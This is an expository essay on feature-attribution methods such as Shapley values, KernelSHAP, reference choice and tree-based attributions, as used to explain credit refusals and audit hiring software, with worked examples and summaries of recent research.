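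*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool for auditing the software that employers use to screen applicants. The tool changes a rejected candidate's sex, race and age group to those of the favoured groups, then rescores the candidate with the same software. To estimate how much each trait mattered, it fits a linear model to the software's scores and reports that model's contributions. Barach calls this explanation "faithful to the reference by construction", where the reference is the fitted linear model. The audit lacks a check of how well that model fits the software's scores, so the contributions may not show how much each trait mattered to the software.

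In the worked case, changing the three traits raises the candidate's score by about 38 points, from 28.1 to 66.3. The contributions in the itemised list are −9.83 for sex, −7.16 for age and −4.52 for race. They add up to −21.5, which leaves more than 16 of the 38 points unaccounted for. Part of the gap may arise because the published algorithm multiplies each weight by the candidate's value without subtracting the favoured group's value. The rest may come from fitting a straight line to scores that don't lie on one.

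Barach acknowledges that the linear model describes strongly non-linear software poorly. But the software in this test was a logistic regression that Barach had trained as a stand-in for a commercial system. Its contributions to the log-odds can be read directly, as with a scorecard, so this should have been an easy case. The re-scored difference of 38 points doesn't depend on the linear model, so I would trust it much more than the breakdown.

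### The Shapley value

Shapley values avoid the choice of kernel width by fixing the weights in advance. In the language of game theory, the features are players sharing a payoff. Let v(T) be the score when the features in the set T have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = (1/d) × Σ [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)] ÷ C(d − 1, |T|)

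The sum runs over every set T of features that leaves out j. Here |T| is the number of features in T, and C(d − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets of that size, so each size gets the same total weight.

Card use can be added to four sets of the other features: the empty set, the late payment alone, the short history alone, and both together. Adding it raises the score by 1, 1, 4 and 4, respectively. Weighting these increases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 and summing them gives card use a Shapley value of 2.5.

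The definition in the first section, an average over all the orders of switching features on, gives the same number:

| Order | Late payment adds | Card use adds | Short history adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, U, S | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| D, S, U | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| U, D, S | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| U, S, D | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| S, D, U | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| S, U, D | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The Shapley ranking differs from the two rankings that use only one step of each order. The "switched on alone" column from the first section uses the first step, and puts the late payment first and short history last. The "switched off alone" column uses the last step, and puts card use first and the late payment last.

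Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, list the four properties that single out this formula:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to v(all features) − v(none). This is completeness under another name.
- *Symmetry*: two features that always have the same effect get the same value.
- *Null player*: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
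- *Additivity*: if a score is the sum of two parts, each feature's value is the sum of its values for the parts.

Shapley proved in the 1950s that no other rule has all four of these properties. In the credit example, we can use them to find the contributions without averaging. Additivity lets us treat 2D, U and 3US separately. The first two terms each involve one feature, which gets all of that term's points. In the third, card use and short history play identical roles, so each gets 1.5 points.

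This argument supports Shapley values as a way to divide a given v, but the properties don't determine which reference to use or how to represent absent features. Efficiency and null player are hard to object to. Symmetry produces the equal split of the interaction, and a lender who thinks the short history matters only because of the card use could reasonably want a different split.

Equal-weight LIME matched the three Shapley values only because no interaction in this model involves more than two features. If we add a term that contributes 3 points only when all three features are present, each feature's Shapley value rises by 1, while each equal-weight LIME coefficient rises by 0.75.

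If p is the weighted share of variations in which a feature is on, the surrogate's coefficients are 2 for the late payment, 1 + 3p for card use and 3p for short history. p is 1/2 when all variations have equal weight, and close to 1 when the weights are concentrated on the applicant. By an identity that Guillermo Owen published in 1972, the Shapley value is the average of such coefficients as p runs evenly from 0 to 1, which gives 2, 2.5 and 1.5 again. Shapley values therefore average over all neighbourhoods, from cases resembling the reference to cases resembling the applicant, rather than identifying the right one.

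### Agreement with contributions read from the model

If a model is purely additive, none of this matters. Suppose the score is a constant plus one curve per feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and fill in absent features by averaging over the population. Switching on feature j then changes the score by

fⱼ(xⱼ) − (population average of fⱼ)

whichever other features are on. An average of identical numbers is that number, so the Shapley value equals the centred contribution that anyone can read from the model. In the two-feature scorecard from the previous section, the Shapley values are −10 for feature A and −17 for feature B, exactly the points below average. Adding or removing one feature at a time gives the same result. On an additive model, these methods can disagree only if they use different references.

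Two conditions apply. First, the explanation must concern the quantity that the model adds up. A scorecard is additive in log-odds but not in the probability of default, so software that explains the probability will give different numbers. Second, the population values must be drawn independently of the features that stay on. As Sarpong and Commey note, drawing them conditionally on those features generally gives different Shapley values when features are correlated.

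Anyone who doubts an implementation can run it on a scorecard and check whether the equality holds. It should pass quickly, since *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, is exact for an additive score once its sample contains enough distinct combinations to determine the coefficients. But passing doesn't show that the estimator can handle interactions, which are the reason for using one.

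### KernelSHAP

With 20 features and a reference averaged over 50 people, the Shapley formula needs about 52 million runs of the model to explain one applicant.

KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, turns the calculation into a regression much like LIME's. It looks for the values φ that minimise

Σ w(T) × [v(T) − v(none) − (sum of φⱼ for j in T)]²

where w(T) = 1 ÷ [C(d, |T|) × |T| × (d − |T|)]

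The sum covers every set except the empty and full ones. The fit must be exact for those two, which guarantees completeness. The solution gives the exact Shapley values if all the other sets are included, and an estimate if only a random sample of them is.

For three features, all six mixed combinations have the same weight. Suppose the software scores only four of them: late payment alone (2), card use alone (1), short history alone (0), and late payment with card use (3). The regression then gives 2.6 for the late payment, 1.8 for the short history and 1.6 for card use. These add up to 6, as they should, but their order is wrong, with card use falling from first place to last.

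A better choice of four combinations removes the error. In *paired sampling*, the software scores each sampled combination together with its complement, which has every switch reversed. If it scores late payment alone (2) with its complement (4), and card use alone (1) with its complement (2), the regression returns exactly 2, 2.5 and 1.5.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the scores of complementary combinations, and the rest of the model's behaviour cancels out. Pairing removes that irrelevant part so that it doesn't affect the regression. They also cite a 2025 proof that paired KernelSHAP recovers the exact values when no interaction involves more than two features. Pairing isn't guaranteed to improve the estimates, since it halves the number of independent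 observations, but it did better on all the datasets in their comparison.

### Recent estimators

KernelSHAP samples very small and very large sets of features most often. With 20 features, it draws a set of size 1 about five times as often as a set of size 10. Musco and Witter replaced this rule with *leverage-score sampling*, which favours the sets that have most influence on a regression. For Shapley values, this method picks each set size with equal probability, then draws a random set of that size.

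They tested the change on tree-based models, for which a specialised algorithm computes the exact answer. On census income data, with ten evaluations per feature, the average squared error relative to the size of the true values was 0.060 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.010 for the optimised version in the standard SHAP software and 0.004 with leverage-score sampling. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 24%, 10% and 6% of the size of the attributions. Over all eight datasets, leverage-score sampling cut the squared error of the optimised version by about half. Pairing had a larger effect, reducing the error by a factor of roughly four or more.

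Musco and Witter prove that a number of evaluations nearly proportional to d log d is enough for a near-optimal fit. It's less clear that theory favours their sampling rule over the original. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives sufficient sample sizes of order d log⁴ d for KernelSHAP and d log² d for the leverage version. *Adalina* (2026) obtains the same order for both sampling rules in a slightly different, unbiased form of KernelSHAP. All of these are upper bounds, so the experiments are better evidence for comparing the two rules.

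Other recent estimators replace the linear model with a more flexible one. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a model such as boosted trees to the sampled scores, compute that model's Shapley values, and correct for its errors. They report estimation errors up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than with leverage-score sampling. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. OddSHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues, adds only interactions that can affect the Shapley values, and uses boosted trees to find the important ones.

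The following mean squared errors, in millionths, come from Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison, with about 100 evaluations per feature. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Estimator | Cancer data, trees (30 features) | Health survey, trees (79 features) | Film reviews, language model (14 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over random orders | 110 | 3,500 | 620 |
| Leverage-score sampling | 32 | 620 | 77 |
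| Regression with correction | 300 | 240 | 31 |
| OddSHAP | 4.2 | 58 | 46 |
| Fixed design, no interactions of five or more features | 0.64 | not reported | 1,600 |

The method in the last row, which assumes there are no interactions among five or more features, has the smallest error on the cancer data and by far the largest on the language model. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that such interactions are negligible in the tree models but not in the neural networks. An estimator's published error is therefore a poor guide to its error on a different type of model.

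All of these methods decide how to sample before seeing any scores. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of combinations based on the scores of earlier ones. It uses a statistical model to predict the unseen scores and estimate the uncertainty of those predictions, then picks the pair that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. On 14 test problems taken together, it had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Other methods did better on a few of the problems with 20 features or fewer.

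Choosing the combinations also takes time. Rundel and colleagues found that the method saves time overall when one evaluation of the model takes a tenth of a second or more, but OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner when an evaluation takes a hundredth of a second. Scorecards and small tree models are much faster than that, so a lender using one would gain little from the method. It is better suited to the large pretrained models that now lead the accuracy rankings.

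### Certifying the order of the list

A small average error can still put the reasons in the wrong order. Suppose the lender estimates each Shapley value in the credit example separately, from ten random sets of other features. The estimate for the late payment is always 2. The estimate for card use averages ten values, each 1 or 4, and falls below 2 about 17% of the time. The estimate for short history averages ten values, each 0 or 3, and rises above 2 just as often. At least one of these errors puts the list in the wrong order in 31% of runs.

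Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether a ranking would hold with more sampling. Their first procedure tests the feature with the highest estimate against each of the others. An ordinary test would confirm first place too often, because a feature can come top partly by luck, so theirs corrects for how the feature was selected. If the feature passes, the procedure confirms first place and tests the second feature against those below it, continuing until a test fails. A second procedure checks only whether the right K features are at the top, in any order. The user chooses the acceptable error rate in advance.

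Both procedures were tested on neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 cases from each dataset and 50 repetitions per case. The rate of wrong confirmations stayed within the chosen limit in every case. The exact values were unknown, so a confirmation counted as wrong if its ranking differed from the most common one across repetitions. The tests assume that the estimates are roughly normal and independent. KernelSHAP's estimates are somewhat correlated because they share samples, but its error rates also stayed within the limit.

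On German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, the procedure failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants tested at a 5% error rate. Allowing a 20% error rate raised the typical number of confirmed places in the ranking from one to two, but US lenders commonly state up to four reasons.

A failed test calls for more samples, but repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds produces too many false confirmations. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways around this. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that remains valid whenever the user stops. StableSHAP throws away the samples for the two features it couldn't separate and draws new ones, in a quantity given by

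n = (z ÷ gap)² × (variance of the first feature + variance of the second)

where the gap is the difference between their estimated contributions, and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. In the credit example, the gap between the late payment and the short history is 0.5 and the variances are 0 and 2.25, so n is about 35. (With only eight combinations it would be quicker to calculate the exact values, but the formula works the same way for thirty features.)

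Goldwasser and Hooker allowed an error rate of up to 10% and asked for the top five features in order. StableSHAP's error rate stayed at or below 10% on all five datasets. SPRT-SHAP didn't confirm a top-five order for any case within its budget. Goldwasser and Hooker also adapted an existing method to certify LIME's rankings. The adapted method's error rate stayed within the limit, but it couldn't confirm a top five on two of the five datasets.

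A lender who needs only the top few reasons can also allocate the samples differently. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) finds that the estimators with the smallest overall error aren't necessarily the best at identifying the top features. Its algorithms concentrate on features near the cut-off and test them on related samples, so some of the noise cancels when comparing two features.

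Sampling cannot separate two features whose contributions are exactly equal, and separating nearly equal ones takes many samples. If the gap in the credit example were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the formula would require about 86,000 samples to settle an order that makes no practical difference. Goldwasser and Hooker criticize an earlier algorithm for accepting any feature within a small margin of the true top K, but I think that margin is sensible for a refusal letter.

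## What each feature is compared with

The lender in the credit example compared the refused applicant with someone who had no late payment, low card use and a long history. If it instead picks an approved applicant with no late payment, high card use and a long history, who scored 1, there are 5 points to divide. Card use is high in both applications, so it gets 0. The late payment still gets 2, and the short history gets all 3 points of the interaction because card use is already high. Card use drops from first place to last, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same.

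The lender approves five of the eight possible profiles, and any of them could serve as the reference:

| Reference | Its score | Late payment | High card use | Short history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| High card use only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Short history only | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Late payment only | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Late payment and short history | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

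The late payment never ranks first in this table, but it can when the results are averaged over a group of references. If three quarters of the group have none of the features and one quarter have only high card use, the late payment averages 2 and the other two features average 1.875 each. The lender can therefore make any of the three features the main reason by choosing the comparison, without any error in the arithmetic.

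### Choosing a reference case

According to Nair and colleagues, the common practice is to compare applicants with someone who has the best or nearly the best value on every feature. They suggest that typical values, such as medians, may be more reasonable. Another option is the nearest profile that the lender would approve. The last row of the example table uses this reference, which gives card use all 4 points and turns the list into a counterfactual explanation. But the line between approval and refusal is itself estimated from data, and each refused applicant would have a different reference, which Nair and colleagues think may be hard to explain to customers.

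In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) suggest giving the reference the applicant's own values for anything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get 0, and the list contains only things the applicant can act on. The "late payment only" row does this for someone who can't erase a late payment. The resulting list is useful as advice, but it leaves out a feature that added 2 points to the score, and a refused applicant may well want to know that their age counted against them.

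The reference also affects how large a bias appears. Suppose hiring software takes 10 points off every woman's score, and 80% of candidates are women. A woman loses 10 points compared with a man, but only 2 compared with the average candidate. This is a better argument for comparing rejected candidates with the favoured group, as Barach's hiring audit does, than the one Barach gives. Barach argues that a comparison with the average could show a shift even for a decision that used no protected information. This can't happen when the audit rescores candidates with the software itself, because software that ignores a trait returns the same score whatever the trait's value.

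### Three ways to leave a feature out

Many explanations compare the applicant with a whole population. To compute Shapley values, the software needs v(T), the score when only the features in the set T have the applicant's values. There are three common ways to fill in the rest. Here x is the applicant, r is a single reference and R is a random member of the population:

- *Single reference*: v(T) = f(x_T, r_rest). The missing values come from one chosen case.
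- *Interventional*: v(T) = the average of f(x_T, R_rest) over the population. The missing values come from random people, whether or not those people resemble the applicant on the features in T.
- *Conditional*: v(T) = the average of f(R) over people whose values in T match the applicant's.

Interventional Shapley values are the single-reference values averaged over everyone in the population. They equal the conditional values when all the features are independent.

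To see how the two differ when features are correlated, take the population from the section on additive models in which 40% of people have both high card use and a short history, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone. Half of the population has a late payment, unrelated to the other two features. Suppose card use is the only known feature. Half of all people have a short history, so the interventional method values the interaction at 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points. Among people with high card use the share is 80%, so the conditional method values it at 2.4. Working through all the sets gives:

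| Feature | Single reference with none of the features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| High card use | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| Short history | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Sum | 6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The late payment is second on the interventional list and last on the conditional one. Both lists explain the gap between the applicant's 6 points and the population average of 2.7. That average is above the refusal threshold of 2.5, so neither list shows how the applicant differs from someone who got the loan.

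Some software simplifies further by drawing each missing feature separately, which also ignores the correlations among the missing features. In this example, that would lower the average score to 2.25 and raise the total to 3.75. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated this version the clearest, although it produces even more combinations of features that no real person has.

More computing power can't settle any of these differences. The popular SHAP software fills in missing values from a background dataset, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing this dataset changes the quantity the software estimates.

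### A feature and its copy

The two population methods differ most clearly when one feature duplicates another. Suppose the model is 2D, half the population has a late payment, and the lender's database contains a second copy of the late-payment record that the model never reads. The applicant has a late payment, so both columns contain a 1.

| Known columns | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
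| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Original only | 2 | 2 |
| Copy only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

With the interventional method, learning the copy never changes the expected score, so the original gets 1 and the copy gets 0. With the conditional method, either column reveals the other, so whichever comes first raises the expected score from 1 to 2 and the second adds nothing. Each therefore gets 0.5.

This is consistent with the null-player property, under which a feature that never changes the score gets zero. Shapley's properties apply to v, and the conditional v does change when the copy becomes known, so they don't guarantee zero for a feature that f doesn't use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains this using the same example with a model half this size.

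### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think the copy should get zero. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what would happen if someone set a few inputs by hand. Doing so leaves the other inputs alone, so the missing values should come from the whole population. The argument requires no theory of what causes late payments in the world, because it concerns only the program. (*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does bring in causal links between features in the world, which gives yet another set of numbers.)

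Sundararajan and Najmi also want unused features to get zero attribution. They trained a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and the conditional method gave credit to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

They also show that a conditional contribution can move in the wrong direction. Suppose the score is 100x + y and the population has three equally common cases of (x, y), which are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For someone with x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 increases the score by one point, but y's contribution drops from about 16 to about −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 in this population, so y = 0 indicates a high score.

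Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for the conditional method because they want v(T) to be the best guess at the applicant's score for someone who knows only the features in T. If high card use and a short history usually go together, someone who knows that an applicant has high card use should also expect a short history. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

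The choice of comparison can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of people's bank transactions, then sorted the features into twelve groups. For one customer, their conditional method attributed the largest increase in predicted risk to one group. Standard KernelSHAP, which draws missing values independently of the known ones, attributed the largest decrease to that same group.

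The experiments on the two sides don't settle which list is right, because each side measured error against the values its own method is meant to estimate. In a simulation with ten dependent features, Aas and colleagues cut the average error from 1.18 with KernelSHAP to 0.20, measured as distance from the exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues found that the interventional method was more accurate for linear models, but they compared the results with each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the interventional value.

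Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right method depends on the purpose. They favour the interventional method for a lender explaining its own model. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and set the top features to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the score changes when that feature moves to its average.

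Their second example is about finding out how the world works. They took gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because these values also gave credit to genes that the model had left out. However, interventional values did about as well when they instead used a type of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours.

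Conditional values can also show that a model relies on proxies for a feature it isn't supposed to use. Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model that didn't include body mass index, and the conditional method still attributed part of the prediction to the index because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. They acknowledge that a simple check for correlations could also reveal this. Adding the index to the explanation reduced the contributions of the features that the model did use. An applicant's feature ranking could therefore depend on which unused columns the analyst included.

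In practice, it can also be hard to find enough people who match the applicant. If every value in the applicant's file is unique in the data, the only match on any feature is the applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi show that all features then get equal contributions, no matter how the model uses them. Aas and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to similar people or assuming a shape for the distribution, but the results depend on the assumptions. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), earlier work on the conditional version almost always gave single estimates, with no reliable margin of error.

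Single-reference and interventional methods are better suited to refusal letters, because a letter is supposed to report what the model used, and a conditional list can include features the model did not use. The conditional method is better suited to questions about the population, such as which features carry the same information or which ones might be proxies for race.

### How often the comparison changes the main reason

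Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of reference matters, using simulated credit-bureau records. They wrote the formula for each person's true risk of default, so they knew the right answer. The records had six blocks of related features: revolving credit (limit, balance and utilisation), delinquency, age of the credit file, recent credit seeking, instalment debt and public records. They trained boosted trees on 100,000 records, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and explained 400 of the refusals. They ran this five times, with new data each time.

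Sudjianto and Burakov compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 applicants who had passed by no more than 0.3 log-odds. One group was chosen at random. The other contained those most similar to the refused applicant, judged by how often the model's trees put the two in the same leaf. They calculated single-reference Shapley values for whole blocks and averaged them over the 50 people in each group.

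Switching from the random reference group to the similar one changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. The overall totals changed much less because many individual changes cancelled out. The share of applicants whose main reason was delinquency fell from 57% to 51%, while the share for revolving credit rose from 26% to 33%. The main reason changed from delinquency to revolving credit for 11% of applicants and the other way for 5%.

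Errors in the model mattered much less. With the random references held fixed, the trained model and the true formula gave the same main reason for 93.2% of applicants. Switching between two defensible groups therefore changed the main reason nearly five times as often as replacing the model with the true formula. The model ranked applicants by risk almost as well as the true formula, so this ratio would probably be smaller for a worse model.

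One applicant shows how the change happens. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the shift was unusually large.

| | Applicant | Random references (average) | Similar references (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit used | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Accounts 30 or more days late | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Accounts 90 or more days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Age of oldest account, in months | 294 | 81 | 181 |
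| **Contribution of delinquency** | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| **Contribution of revolving credit** | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| **Contribution of file age** | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| **Total gap in log-odds** | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references used as much of their card limits as the applicant did but had far fewer late accounts, so delinquency explains more than the whole gap. The similar references all had a late account. Matching on delinquency removed much of that difference, and the remaining gap came mostly from card use. Comparing the applicant with people who passed despite late payments shows what else went wrong, while comparing them with the random group gives a better idea of how much the late payments counted against them.

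With random references, the second reason is file age, which counts against an applicant whose oldest account is more than 24 years old. The calculation is correct, because Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately made young files less risky than old ones at high card use, and most of the random references had much younger files.

### Scoring people who could not exist

Single-reference and interventional methods both score mixed records, which combine some of the applicant's values with someone else's. If one column is a copy of another, a mixed record might show a late payment in the original but not in the copy. Nobody has such a record, so the training data don't show how the model should score it.

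This matters because two models can agree about every real person and still get different explanations. Let C be the copy of D, and compare the model 2D with the model 6D − 4C. Both give 2 points to everyone with a late payment and 0 to everyone else. The interventional contributions are 1 and 0 for the first model, but 3 and −2 for the second. The conditional method gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both. Janzing and colleagues could fairly reply that these are different programs and that the interventional numbers describe each one correctly. Still, an applicant has little use for a difference that shows up only in impossible records. (Such records also leave room for manipulation by a dishonest model owner.)

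Switching related features together removes many of these combinations. If D and C form one block, the block gets 1 point in both models. Sudjianto and Burakov's revolving block works this way because changing a balance without changing the utilisation would create an impossible record. Shanklin and colleagues describe a similar method for credit refusals, in which each block corresponds to a reason the lender could give the applicant.

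*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead multiplies the score of each mixed record by the record's probability. Impossible records then get a value of zero, but the contributions no longer add up to the difference in score. An unused feature is guaranteed a contribution of zero only if it also does not affect a record's probability. In the copy example, the copy would again get half the credit if the reference person had no late payment.

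Sudjianto and Burakov could measure the model's error on mixed records because their formula gives a true risk for any record. The typical error was between 0.24 and 0.27 log-odds, about the same as for real refused applicants (0.23 to 0.30). For 5% of mixed records, the error exceeded roughly half a log-odds unit. An error of that size is small compared with the average gap of 1.48 but large compared with the average contribution of instalment debt, which was 0.03.

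These figures are reassuring about blocks and near-passing references. They are weaker evidence about methods that switch thirty separate features or draw references from the whole population, which can produce much stranger mixtures. Sudjianto and Burakov also didn't check whether the combinations across blocks were plausible.

### Evidence about default instead of points in a score

All the contributions so far divide up a score. A credit analyst may want to know something else, which is how much a feature reveals about the risk of default once the rest of the file is known. Sudjianto and Burakov define the *conditional weight of evidence* to measure this:

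log-odds of default given the whole file − log-odds of default given the file without block j

Suppose the default rate is 10% among applicants whose files match this applicant's on everything but revolving credit, and 20% among those who also match on revolving credit. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so revolving credit supplies ln 2.25 = 0.81 units of evidence. The calculation compares the applicant's revolving credit with that of people whose files are otherwise the same, and involves no approved applicant.

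In the simulation, using less than 20% of the card limit had an ordinary scorecard weight of −1.71 (strongly favourable). Its conditional weight averaged only −0.49 for people with established files and −0.12 for people with young files, because a clean payment history already provided most of the same favourable information.

Among refused applicants, revolving credit contributed 0.42 on average to the gap with random references, but its conditional weight of evidence averaged 0.19. Duplicate columns are the extreme case of overlapping information. If two columns hold the same record of late payments, removing either one loses no information, so both get a conditional weight of zero, however informative late payments are. Conditional weights don't generally add up to the total evidence in the file, but averaging over all the orders in which blocks could become known produces a version that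 does.

For the applicant in the table, the true conditional weights were 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit, so both blocks counted against the applicant, delinquency more heavily. These weights are the same whichever group of passing applicants the lender chooses, but they don't determine which group to use for the refusal letter. Sudjianto and Burakov say that conditional weight of evidence is not a reason for refusal, because the letter has to explain the model's score.

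The evidence for each feature also depends on the population used to calculate it. Lenders usually see repayment only from people they accepted. If they turned away applicants with high card use, the accepted applicants with otherwise similar files will have lower card use. In the simulation, calculating the evidence from accepted borrowers instead of all applicants changed refused applicants' weights by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency.

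## Tree ensembles: leaf values, paths and TreeSHAP

A lender that scores applicants with boosted trees can read part of the calculation directly, as with a scorecard. The model consists of many small decision trees. Each tree applies yes/no tests, such as whether card use is above 80%, that lead to a *leaf*, an end point that holds a number. The applicant's score is the sum of these numbers, one from each tree.

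Three trees are enough to hold the lender's model from the credit example, f = 2D + U + 3US:

| Tree | What it tests | Applicant's leaf value | Reference's leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late payment | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | High card use | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | High card use, then short history | 3 | 0 |
| Score | | 6 | 0 |

The leaf values are model-native, but they give one value per tree, and a real model may have hundreds of trees. In an EBM without pair terms, each tree uses a single feature, so the values can be added up by feature. Ordinary boosted trees can combine features, so attributing the score to individual features requires a rule for dividing the third tree's 3 points among the features it uses.

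The third tree could instead test history first and card use second without changing any applicant's score. These two layouts, *card-first* and *history-first*, make a good test of any such rule, because a rule that treats them differently depends on something other than the scores.

### Credit along the path

One simple method records, at each node of a tree, the mean output for the training cases that pass through it. Each test sends the applicant to a new node, and the method attributes the change in mean to the feature tested. The software page *tree explainer* traces the idea to a 2011 paper on regression models and a 2014 blog post, "Interpreting random forests". Researchers usually call the results Saabas values, after the post's author.

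Suppose the four combinations of card use and history are equally common. The third tree's average output is then 0.75. In the card-first layout, high card use raises it to 1.5 and the short history then raises it to 3, so card use gets 0.75 and short history gets 1.5. The history-first layout swaps these two values. If half the population has a late payment, the whole model's ranked list in the card-first layout is short history (1.5), card use (1.25), late payment (1). In the history-first layout it is card use (2), late payment (1), short history (0.75), so short history drops from the applicant's main reason to the least important.

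Features tested later get more credit. If reaching a leaf requires five independent features, each present in half the population, and every other leaf has a value of zero, the first feature tested gets 1/32 of the leaf's value and the last gets half. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) find this particularly troubling in *Explainable AI for Trees* because training tends to put the most important features near the top.

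Credit can even fall when a feature starts to matter more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* demonstrates this with two models of a patient's risk, for which the numbers work out as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither symptom, or fever only | 0 | 0 |
| Output with cough only | 0 | 10 |
| Output with both | 80 | 90 |
| First test in the tree | Fever | Cough |
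| Path credit for fever and cough | 20 and 40 | 40 and 25 |
| Shapley values for fever and cough | 30 and 30 | 30 and 35 |

Model B adds 10 points for a cough, but the path credit for cough drops from 40 to 25 because its tree tests for cough first.

A path follows only one of the feature orders that a Shapley value averages over. Averaging the card-first and history-first results gives 1.125 for each feature, which is its Shapley value. Lundberg and colleagues prove that averaging path results also gives Shapley values for yes/no features in an infinite collection of fully grown random trees. The proof doesn't cover a boosted model, which has a finite number of trees that are far from random.

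### Subtracting one person's leaves from another's

Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, explains a refusal by comparing the refused person's leaf values with those of an approved person. The method subtracts one list from the other, tree by tree. Trees in which both people reach the same leaf contribute zero, and the other differences add up exactly to the gap between the two scores.

In the second step, Luzio finds the *decisive split* in each tree where the two people reach different leaves. This is the first test that sends them in different directions, and Luzio assigns the tree's whole difference to the feature in that test.

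The table below explains one refusal in HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit lines. Scores run from 0 to 1, higher is better, and the approval threshold was 0.50. The refused applicant scored 0.151, and the approved person scored 0.733. Contributions are in log-odds.

| Feature | Applicant | Approved person | Credit from leaf differences | Number of trees | Effect of changing it alone |
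|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card burden (%) | 81 | 0 | 2.260 | 75 | 1.110 |
| Months since oldest account opened | 85 | 160 | 0.197 | 16 | 0.081 |
| Average age of accounts, in months | 38 | 74 | 0.182 | 14 | 0.291 |
| Instalment loans with a balance | 1 | 2 | 0.050 | 2 | 0.029 |
| Instalment burden (%) | missing | 84 | 0.045 | 11 | 0.013 |
| Sum | | | 2.734 | 118 | 1.524 |

The credits add up to 2.734, exactly the gap between the two scores. But changing the card burden alone raises the score by 1.110, less than half of the 2.260 in its row. Clearing the card balances would therefore have raised the score only to about 0.35, still below the threshold. A reader could easily conclude otherwise, because the applicant needed about 1.73 and the row shows 2.260. Ranking by the last column also swaps the second and third reasons. Luzio reports both columns and attributes the difference to interactions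 between features.

Luzio also checked the sums for 2,060 cases from five datasets. A separate program recomputed each gap in score from the tables alone, with an error of at most 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. An auditor can therefore check the arithmetic without access to the model. But the check can't detect a poor division among features, because the total would be just as exact if someone assigned each tree to a feature at random.

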